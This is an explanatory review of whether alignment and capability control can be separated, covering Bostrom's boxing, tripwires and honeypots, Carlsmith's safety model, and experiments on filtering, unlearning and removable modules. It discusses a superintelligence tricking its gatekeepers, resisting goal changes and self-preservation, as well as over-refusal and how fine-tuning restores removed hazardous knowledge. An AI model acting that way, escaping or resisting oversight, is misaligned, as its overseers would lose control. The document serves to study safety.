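# Alignment research and AI capability control: whether the two can be separated in reducing catastrophic risk

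## What alignment and capability control are, and four ways they could be separate

AI alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, users or society intend. AI capability control means restricting what AI can do, either by limiting a particular system or by slowing the development of more capable ones. People pursue both to try to prevent a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

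Such a catastrophe could happen in two main ways. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. In misuse, people use an AI system to cause harm, for example by having it help with a biological weapon. Alignment affects these dangers differently because alignment is always to a particular party. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and notes that a system aligned to its developer may well refuse its user. By the same definition, a system that pursues the objectives a terrorist intends is aligned to the terrorist.

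Alignment and capability control sometimes compete for the same people and attention. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes advocates who want the AI safety community to more or less give up on technical safety work and push for restraint on development instead. Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours serious effort on restraint and still thinks the advocates are wrong. Who is right depends partly on how much alignment research can help if restricting capabilities is the main thing keeping people safe.

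### Bostrom's distinction

The terms "motivational control" and "capability control" are older than today's AI systems. Both were keywords of Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about confined systems that only answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the pair its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people.

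Bostrom treats controlling an AI as what economists call a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone hires another person to carry out their wishes and the two have different interests. The sponsor of an AI project has this problem with the developers, and the developers have a less familiar version of it with the system they build. They can't establish that the system is safe by watching it behave well, since a system too weak to get away with anything has reason to behave well whatever its goals. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), the legal philosopher John Danaher sums up the remaining options. Developers can limit the system's abilities so that it poses no threat whatever its motivations, which Bostrom calls capability control, or they can make sure that its motivations are benevolent or at least harmless, which he calls motivation selection.

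*Superintelligence 13*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, describes the main methods of capability control. Boxing confines the system so that as little as possible passes between it and the outside world, though a system that exchanged nothing would be useless. Incentive methods leave the system's abilities intact and arrange its surroundings so that it has reason to cooperate. For instance, developers might make distant rewards count for so little that a long-term plot is not worth the short-term risk of detection. Stunting limits the system's intelligence or its information, but a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a strong one may infer a great deal from very little information. Tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that trigger a shutdown if it crosses some boundary. Developers can include "honey pots", which are tempting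 opportunities to misbehave.

Incentives fit oddly in that list because they change what the system has reason to do rather than what it is able to do. They work only if the reward or punishment bears on the system's goals, so the distinction between the two families was a little blurred from the start.

Motivation selection also takes several forms, and EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four. With direct specification, developers would write down the desired goals or rules. With domesticity, they would give the system modest ambitions. With indirect normativity, they would describe a procedure by which the system should work out what people would want. With augmentation, they would start from a mind whose motives are already decent, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent. Present-day alignment developed from motivation selection, though developers now mostly shape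 a model's behaviour with examples and feedback during training.

Bostrom regarded capability control as temporary, mainly because containment is unreliable. The reading group's notes on a later chapter, *Superintelligence 20*, describe it as a short-term measure: at some point people will want to choose what AI systems are motivated to do. In remarks in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom said that limits could help early in development but did not expect anyone to keep a superintelligence contained "even for a short time", because it might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

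Timing makes this worse. In a piece for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher explains that on Bostrom's view either kind of method has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards its lead may be too large for anyone to constrain it. Motivations are also hard to time, as the notes on the later chapter mention, because an unintelligent system may be unable to represent human values and a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its goals. On this view, capability control gives people time to get the motivations right.

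Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, objected that it gave too little attention to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That seems a fair point about one machine in one building, but it is much less reassuring if the system runs in many data centres at once or has already copied itself elsewhere. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* raise a different worry, that boxing or stunting an AI only delays the problem until someone less careful builds an unconstrained one. They add that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. If so, a temporary measure could be enough.

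### Limits on a model and restraint on development

Since Bostrom's book, people have come to use "capability control" for two rather different activities, and it helps to give them separate names.

Capability limits are restrictions on what a particular model can do, or on what anyone can make it do. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses this meaning and calls for hard limits that hold even when someone is trying to extract the forbidden behaviour. It contrasts these limits with alignment, which depends on context. A request that is fine in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by disguising harmful requests as educational ones. A hard limit would rule out detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, regardless of who asks or why. Developers can try to impose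 such limits through the training data, the model itself or the software around it.

A limit may either suppress an ability that a model still has or remove it. A model that has only learned to refuse questions about pathogens still has the knowledge, and someone may bring it out by retraining the model or finding the right prompt. The difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and modify.

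Siddiqui and colleagues also connect the distinction to the alignment tax, the performance, time or money that developers give up to make a system aligned. They conjecture that most of this tax comes from capability control, and point to models that refuse harmless requests because of their safety guardrails. But they acknowledge that developers usually train for both goals in the same process, so it is hard to tell which goal caused the loss.

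Capability restraint means slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide to. A single company can also restrain itself by using its lead over competitors to do safety work.

Bostrom's point about gatekeepers is an argument against relying on limits for a system that already exists. It has little force against restraint, since a system that nobody has built cannot trick anyone. But restraint works fully only if everyone able to build the dangerous system holds back, whereas a developer can limit its own model without anyone else's agreement. A pause would not make today's models less capable, and limiting one model, however carefully, does not stop a rival from training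 a stronger one.

Some measures fall between alignment and capability limits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against a model with the wrong goals. Developers try to train an aligned model, and in case that fails, they add measures such as access control, as a company would for an employee who might be a spy. These measures count as capability limits because they restrict what the model is allowed to do without changing its goals. "Safety mechanism" is a general term for any technical measure that reduces the harm a system does, such as training, filters or monitoring.

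### Keeping the capability frontier inside the safety range

How do these activities fit together? Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an essay from 2025, offers a simple model with three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves.
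- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

The model treats AI capability as a single scale. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable system it can build at a given time (Carlsmith counts the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far). Its safety range is the range of capability it can develop and use safely. The aim is to keep the frontier, F, at or below the top of the safety range, S, at all times. Safety progress raises S, restraint holds F back, and the developer uses risk evaluation to track both.

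Suppose, for illustration, that F starts at 50 and rises by 10 a year, while S starts at 60 and rises by 5. The frontier leaves the safety range after two years. Halving the growth of F or doubling the growth of S would prevent this. But a developer who believed S started at 75 would see no problem for five years, and would be in danger for the last three without knowing it.

Carlsmith illustrates safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint with an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime safely, risk evaluation is a flashlight that shows where it is, and restraint is the patience the explorers need to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

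"Safety progress" is broader than alignment. It includes shaping an AI's motivations, restricting its options, and hardening the rest of the world against attack. In another essay, *Option control*, Carlsmith separates "motivation control" from "option control", roughly updating Bostrom's pair. So boxing, which Bostrom classed as capability control, counts for Carlsmith as safety progress, while only restrictions on development count as capability restraint. Comparing claims about whether "safety" can succeed without "capability control" requires checking which division each writer uses.

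With several developers, the condition has to hold for each one, given its own frontier and range. One company's caution does not make the others careful, and fear of falling behind gives all of them a reason to take risks. Carlsmith acknowledges other simplifications in the model. Capability has many dimensions, risk comes in degrees with no sharp line at S, and a developer that could build a system safely may still choose an unsafe way.

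How S and F move may also come to depend on AI itself. Carlsmith describes a capability feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI, and a safety feedback loop, in which people use AI systems to improve the security factors. Automated alignment research, which AI systems largely carry out, is part of the safety loop. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

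### Able and willing

The risk from any single AI system depends on whether it could cause a catastrophe and whether it would. Uuk and colleagues make this distinction between capabilities, which could let a system act in ways that make it uncontrollable, and propensities, which indicate whether it would use them that way. Combining the two questions gives four cases. "Would" must include causing a catastrophe because a user asked, since otherwise the four cases would leave out misuse.

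| | It would not | It would |
|---|---|---|
| It could cause a catastrophe | Safety rests on alignment | Nothing stands in the way |
| It could not cause a catastrophe | Safety rests on both | Safety rests on limits or restraint |

If a system could design a pandemic virus but reliably refuses to, whoever asks, only its alignment protects people. That protection depends on the system's goals being what people think they are, and on nobody being able to change them. If a system would help with the virus but lacks the knowledge, only its inability protects people, and the protection ends if someone supplies the knowledge or if its developer builds a more capable successor with the same goals. When a system is neither able nor willing, one of these safeguards can fail without disaster. Everybody is trying to avoid a system that is both able and willing, and in principle either changing what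 it is willing to do or removing its ability would be enough. Restraint works a step earlier, by keeping developers from building systems with the dangerous ability.

By the same logic, Uuk and colleagues claim that alignment to the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and an unaligned one may too if the safety measures around it are strong enough. They warn that the strength required depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable one.

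Real systems do not fit neatly into these categories. In the introduction to the series that includes *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith complains that discussion of alignment focuses on complete alignment and on safety against arbitrarily bad motivations, and neglects the cases in between, even though human relations have always been of this kind. Most people are fairly decent and are also constrained by safeguards such as locked doors.

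It is also hard to find out which case a system belongs to. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, covering models released up to mid-2025. No study was strong enough to support a firm judgement that a property was present, largely because the tests took place in artificial settings. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They present the eight properties as capabilities, but alongside persuasion and autonomous replication they include self-preservation, which sounds more like a tendency. They acknowledge that capabilities and tendencies are sometimes difficult to distinguish.

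### Four senses of "separate"

When someone says that alignment and capability control are separate, or that they are not, the claim could be about any of four things.

Separation in definition means that a system can be aligned without anyone having limited its capabilities, or limited without anyone having aligned it. Examples are enough to test this, and the places to look for them are listed in the table above.

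Separation in research means that work on alignment leaves capability control unchanged, and vice versa. It fails if alignment research has spillovers, which are capability advances that come from safety research. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully might also make it a better product. Separation could also fail in the opposite direction, if alignment researchers need to study more capable models and capability control keeps them from getting those models.

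Alignment and capability control are separate in effect if the value of one does not depend on the amount of the other. Write R(a, c) for the probability of catastrophe given an amount a of alignment and an amount c of capability control. The two are separate in effect if adding a given amount of alignment lowers R by the same number of percentage points at every level of c. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 40% with neither, 30% with alignment alone and 25% with capability control alone, so alignment by itself is worth 10 points. If the risk with both is 15%, alignment is still worth 10 points once control is in place, and the two are separate. If the risk with both is 5%, alignment is worth 20 points once control is in place, and the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. If the risk with both is 20%, alignment is worth only 5 points,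 and they are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. Whether the two count as separate depends on measuring risk reduction in percentage points rather than proportions. If alignment always cut the remaining risk by a quarter, its proportional effect would be independent of control, but it would remove fewer percentage points, and so save fewer expected lives, the lower control had already brought the risk.

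Alignment research and capability control are separate in decisions if people can choose each without considering the other. A government could decide on a pause without asking how alignment research is going, and a laboratory could set its alignment budget without asking whether a pause is likely. The decisions can be linked even when the effects are separate, because both can draw on the same researchers, money or political goodwill.

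Alignment and capability control could be separate in one sense but not in others. A car's steering and brakes, for example, are different parts, and engineers can improve either without changing the other. But the benefit of better steering depends on how fast the car is going, and a sensible buyer asks about both. Alignment and capability control may or may not be related in this way. The answers may also differ between limits and restraint, since an alignment technique could make a model easier to limit while giving its developer a reason to build the next one sooner.

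## Limits on what one model can do

The simplest way to test whether alignment and capability control are separate concepts is to look at a single model. Developers have limited a model without aligning it, and changed a model's limits without changing its goals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models that knew very little about biological weapons, without training them to follow instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Because the products share an underlying model, they share whatever goals it has, but their limits differ. The public version, Claude Fable 5, sends flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 keeps its cyber abilities, but only vetted cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure can use it.

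Alignment research and capability control are separate by definition. It is less obvious that developers should treat them as separate goals, or that anyone can limit a model as firmly as the definition suggests.

### The case for a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues observe that developers currently treat limits as an implicit part of alignment. Siddiqui and colleagues think this is a mistake, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

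1. Alignment depends on context.
2. People can misrepresent the context, and attackers often do.
3. Some abilities are so dangerous that a model should not offer them in any context.
4. So alignment alone is not enough, and developers should pursue hard limits as a goal of their own.

Suppose someone asks how to make a pathogen more lethal and claims to teach a course on biosecurity. A model that decides by context has to judge whether the claim is true, with no way to check it. If the model instead has a hard limit against helping with such requests, it refuses whether or not the claim is true.

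The third step is stronger than the argument needs. Vaccine researchers have legitimate uses for some dangerous knowledge. So do cyber defenders, which is why Mythos 5 exists. In these cases, the developer checks the context by vetting the user instead of leaving the model to infer it from a conversation. The argument needs only the weaker premise that, for some abilities, the user's word should not be enough. That premise still supports limits that don't rely on the model's judgement, though many of them would no longer be absolute. Guidance on deadlier pathogens may be one of the few cases where a ban for everyone is right.

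A limit differs from alignment because it is supposed to hold whether or not the model cooperates. Training a model to treat a rule as having no exceptions would still be alignment, even though the rule is absolute. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that many alignment methods also work as tools for control, so the separation they propose is mainly between goals rather than techniques.

### Training data, learning and the deployed system

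Siddiqui and colleagues sort the tools for limiting a model into three layers, according to where in a model's life a developer applies them.

Developers can limit a model's abilities by choosing its training data. They can filter hazardous documents out of a large collection, assemble only material that teaches the abilities they want, or generate synthetic text. In principle, nobody can then extract the hazardous knowledge, because the model never acquired it. But this works only if developers find nearly all the text that produces an ability, and researchers can't yet reliably trace abilities to particular documents. If the ability appears anyway, the developer has to pay to train the model again.

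At the learning layer, developers change the model's parameters or its internal activity. They can train it on examples of refusals or reward answers that human raters prefer. Both methods mostly suppress an ability and can fail in situations that the training did not cover. Adversarial training teaches the model to resist a simulated attacker that tries to bring the ability out, but the defence may not hold against attacks that differ from the simulated ones. Unlearning aims to erase an ability from a finished model through further training, but the evidence below suggests that it usually only suppresses the ability.

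At the system layer, developers put software around the model without changing the model itself. Classifiers screen requests and answers, monitors check the model's written reasoning, and access rules control its use of tools. All of these measures are suppression by design. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, and the checks slow the system down. For tools, though, this layer can provide a firm guarantee, which the other layers cannot. If the software tracks which information came from untrusted sources, it can block a bank transfer influenced by that information, whatever the model outputs. The guarantee holds only if the information is labeled correctly, and the tracking can take more computation than generating the answer.

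Since each layer has its own weakness, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using all three. How much that helps depends on how well each layer works, and experiments since 2025 have produced a good deal of evidence on the data and learning layers.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether keeping a dangerous subject out of a model's training data would prevent the model from learning it when someone later tried to teach it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). To build the filter, they used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on biothreat-related topics. The stronger version of the filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier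 for a second check.

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions, with no visible loss in unrelated abilities.

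O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

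Filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but combining fine-tuning with supplied passages overcame every defence in the study. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that confident errors would be harder to correct than ignorance. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores.

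Dropping whole documents wastes harmless text when only a sentence is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for using them on much larger systems.

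Limiting what a model knows about a subject can make it easier to train the model to refuse questions about it, so capability limits do not always get in the way of alignment. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and found that a model trained with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary questions. A model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. They suggest that refusing is easy when a model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. Their models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not expect them to refuse some medical questions and answer others.

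Developers can also train a model against the text they filter out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and then, once every 50 training steps, used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion parameters, it took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was only about threefold at the smallest model size. The model also lost some ability in biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, and the loss was slightly larger than with filtering alone.

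Two million tokens is about as much text as twenty novels, which is a small obstacle. Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood 300 million in the earlier study by O'Brien and colleagues, which used a different test. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the most efficient way to retrain each model and measured when it could predict medical papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. A model can probably get a long way on that measure by learning the papers' style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about the content. The ratios within each study seem informative, but the absolute numbers are not a reliable measure of how much retraining it takes to break a safeguard.

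### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Filtering has to happen before or during training, which is inconvenient for a developer who already has a finished model. Unlearning can be done after training, but unlearned knowledge often returns, and can do so by accident.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares a model that has unlearned some material with one retrained without it. After harmless fine-tuning, the unlearned model tends to recover the material, though ideally both models would remain ignorant of it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) investigates why by tracking the weights of individual neurons, and finds that some knowledge survives the erasure. When fine-tuning on unrelated material brought a concept back, the weights mostly moved back along the path they had taken during erasure. This suggests that unlearning nudges a model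 out of a state to which it easily returns.

If so, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A more informative test measures how much retraining it takes to restore the score and compares that with what a model that had never learned the subject would need. Even this test can show only that a particular attempt to recover the knowledge failed. Siddiqui and colleagues regard certifying that an ability is absent, and not merely unobserved, as an unsolved problem.

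### Storing dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A middle course is to let the model learn the dangerous material but control where it is stored, so that the developer can delete that part later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a method they call selective gradient masking. They trained a small model (254 million parameters) on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the subject to remove. They reserved a small group of parameters for biology in each block of the network. Biology articles could change only the reserved parameters, and the model was trained on some of the other articles with those parameters switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

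Restoring the model's knowledge of biology then took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method. But a model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 350, so masking was no harder to reverse than filtering. Masking also slowed training by 5 or 6 percent.

Its advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. A filter would have let all of that text through. With masking, the rest of the model learned only about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as it normally would from one million. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, they seem to absorb more of it even from unlabelled text. Real training data is full of labelling errors, so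 this tolerance could matter more than a few percent of computing power.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Their models have separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off, so a single training run gives 16 versions. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off removed about as much knowledge as filtering would have. When half the labels were missing, it removed considerably more than filtering did. An unlearning method they tried for comparison mostly failed once they fine-tuned the model on a small sample of the forgotten subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary and says the company has not used the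 method in any production model and may never do so.

These methods require training a model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead modified finished open-weight mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. They added new experts, trained the model to concentrate hazardous knowledge in them, and then removed them. On the model Qwen3.5, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, accuracy rose to 42.8% in their model, while in one treated with RMU it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to its original level.

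That comparison somewhat favours the new method. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the removable experts still attached, so that hazardous knowledge could collect in them, and then removed them. This is sensible for a developer preparing a release, but someone who downloads the public version would be fine-tuning a model without those experts, and the figures do not measure how quickly the knowledge would return in that case. On another model, Intern-S2, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the experts attached.

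### Would a fully aligned model need limits?

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that there should be a hard backstop even if a fully aligned model would refuse dangerous requests, because disguised ones could still get through.

The reply works best if "fully aligned" refers only to a model's goals. A model with good goals can still be deceived, just as a pharmacist with excellent motives can fill a forged prescription. A defender of the objection could answer that a good pharmacist refuses when a prescription looks doubtful and the drug is dangerous enough, and that a fully aligned model would be equally careful. That seems right, but a model that reliably refused everyone whose story it could not check would be following a rule very close to a hard limit.

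The larger difficulty is that nobody can currently establish that a model is fully aligned, or prevent someone with access to its parameters from changing its goals. Uuk and colleagues count alignment to the developer as sufficient for control, but that claim concerns loss of control and gives little reassurance about misuse. A model that faithfully served a malicious user would be more dangerous if it had the knowledge. So even if the objection holds for an ideal model, it is not a reason to leave limits off a real one.

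Limits cannot replace alignment either. O'Brien and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which filtering toxic text out of the training data did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering can change what a model knows without changing its inclinations, which fits the separation in definition rather well.

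It also makes filtering more useful against misuse than against loss of control. Cybersecurity is the only subject in these experiments that an AI system would particularly need to escape human control. Planning, persuasion and general programming skill would be more relevant, but developers are trying to improve those abilities. If a model with bad goals has them, the developer can rely only on alignment and on the software around the model.

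### Can dangerous knowledge be cut out cleanly?

Virology helps people make vaccines as well as weapons. Critics of removing dangerous knowledge from a model argue that it is too entangled with everything else the model has learned for anyone to take it out without damaging the rest.

The experiments support a modest version of this. Jin and colleagues found that removing hazardous biology lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad academic test, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across their models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline. So the removal mostly harms neighbouring subjects and leaves general reasoning fairly intact, which is acceptable for most users but not for biologists.

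Other fields may be harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can separate abilities as closely related as attacking computer systems and defending them. Jin and colleagues removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5 and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points, but MMLU is a broad academic test that would barely reflect a decline in the model's ability to defend networks.

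The way a model learns two abilities may partly determine how entangled they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes a study in which a model was trained on one task before another and stored the two in separable circuits. Later refusal training could target one of them more precisely.

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. Models have learned more than their training data seemed to contain before; Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from scraps of it in English documents. Roland and colleagues, discussing their method on the forum LessWrong, reply that removal is still worthwhile because a model that has to reconstruct virology from material in a conversation needs more computation than one that already knows it, and a developer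 can watch for the attempt. But monitoring helps only where a developer is watching, and the extra computation will probably matter less as models get better at reasoning.

Siddiqui and colleagues reply to critics that making an ability more expensive to extract is valuable, even if a very well-funded attacker could still afford it. This is persuasive, since most people who might misuse a model have limited money and expertise. But it weakens the original contrast with alignment, because a determined attacker can overcome such limits. In practice, alignment and capability removal both protect only to a degree, and the remaining difference is how they fail. Alignment can fail because a model misjudges a request, while a removed ability comes back only if someone supplies the knowledge or the model reconstructs it.

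### What causes the alignment tax?

Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that limits cause most of the alignment tax, based mainly on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Models do over-refuse, but one could just as well call this poor alignment as an effect of limits, because a model that refuses a harmless question is failing to do what its user wants, and usually what its developer wants too. Anyone testing the conjecture would need to decide how to classify over-refusal first, or the definitions would determine the answer.

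The most direct test would compare four versions of one pretrained model: one with alignment training, one with limits, one with both and one with neither. Researchers would measure how well each version does on harmless tasks, including tasks close to the forbidden subjects, and record what it cost to make. If limits alone reduced performance more than alignment training alone, that would support the conjecture. The version with both would show whether the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses. The alignment training would have to leave out refusals of dangerous requests, which may be awkward to arrange.

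Commercial products allow part of such a comparison. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Giving both the same harmless questions about biology and security would measure how much the extra safeguards reduce usefulness, but not the effect of alignment, because the underlying model is the same in both.

Existing results suggest that the drawbacks of limiting a model depend heavily on the layer at which the limit is applied. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities from filtering, and Shilov and colleagues lost a few percent of their computing power to masking. Classifiers can be a greater burden on users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier because the alternative was to hold the model back until a more precise one was ready. A broad classifier blocks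 more harmless questions along with the harmful ones, so biologists presumably bore much of the burden. The conjecture may turn out to be right about refusals and classifiers but wrong about filtering. That would probably fit Siddiqui and colleagues' argument that spreading limits across the layers has fewer drawbacks than relying on training after the fact.

### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, the system layer no longer protects anyone, because whoever runs the model chooses the software around it. Limits from the learning layer remain at first, but users can erode them by fine-tuning, sometimes without meaning to. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data is the strongest defence for open-weight models. The experiments support this, though storing knowledge in a removable part of the model and deleting that part before release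 may work about as well.

The order of importance is different for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Classifiers and monitors can catch a user who supplies hazardous documents or leads the model to reconstruct missing knowledge, and the developer can improve these safeguards after release. The ability to use supplied documents can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and give trusted users a separate database containing it. With an open-weight model, anyone can supply the documents, nobody monitors how they use the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies if a safeguard turns out to be weak.

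In assessing how much protection filtering gives in that situation, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a large amount, since an attacker able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect attackers to be limited more by a shortage of good training material. The dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to create, even though they were designed to be fairly harmless. A dangerous collection might be harder to assemble, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort an effective one would take. They also note that a person who can find a hazardous document can read it without a model's help, which limits the added risk when a filtered model can use it too.

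Limits on closed models also protect less if comparable open models without those limits are released soon afterwards. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the gap between closed models and comparable open ones at six to twelve months. Some developers of open models filter their training data, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the documents published with models often omit how much data they removed. This makes it hard to compare how well the filtering worked.

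## Whether safety research also advances capabilities

Alignment research often makes models more capable, because a model that correctly interprets what people want and reliably does it is more useful. Filtering virology out of a model's training data, by contrast, does not improve the model at other tasks. Capability gains from alignment research can lead to dangerous systems sooner, so anyone who relies mainly on limiting capabilities has reason to be wary of it. The important questions are how large these gains are and whether the risk they add cancels the safety benefit.

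### Differential technological development

The usual standard for judging such cases is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would involve promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential. People evade bans, and with a technology like self-replicating nanobots, a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people have more influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order.

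In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommend the idea to research funders and regulators, and name AI as one of the fields where it looks promising. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) applies it to AI research done by AI systems. Safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If so, automation could produce dangerous abilities before the safeguards against them.

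This standard compares how much a project advances safety with how much it advances capabilities, so a project can be worthwhile despite some spillover. In the first section's invented example, the capability frontier F starts at 50 and rises by 10 a year, the top of the safety range S starts at 60 and rises by 5 a year, and F overtakes S after two years. A project that raises S by 1 and leaves F alone delays this to 2.2 years. A project that raises S by 3 and F by 1 delays it to 2.4 years, so it is the better project despite its spillover. But if the second project also speeds up capability research slightly, so that F rises by 11 a year instead of 10, F overtakes S after two years, just as it would have without the project.

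The safety and capability gains from published research may also go to different developers. A careless developer can adopt the part of a method that makes its systems more capable and ignore the part that makes them safer.

Applying the standard also requires judging which dangers are largest. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, arguing that it would help with many other risks and that people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger can accept the same standard and reach the opposite conclusion.

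### How learning from human feedback became a product

The best-known example of safety research advancing capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment work and is now commonly used to make chatbots. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly.

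Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to act in ways they would rate highly. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. His RLHF work was meant to show that they were wrong and prepare the ground for harder projects, such as having AI systems help people judge work they could not check alone. OpenAI's first project succeeded in 2017. A larger team finished applying the method to language models in 2019, and others at the company then put it into production.

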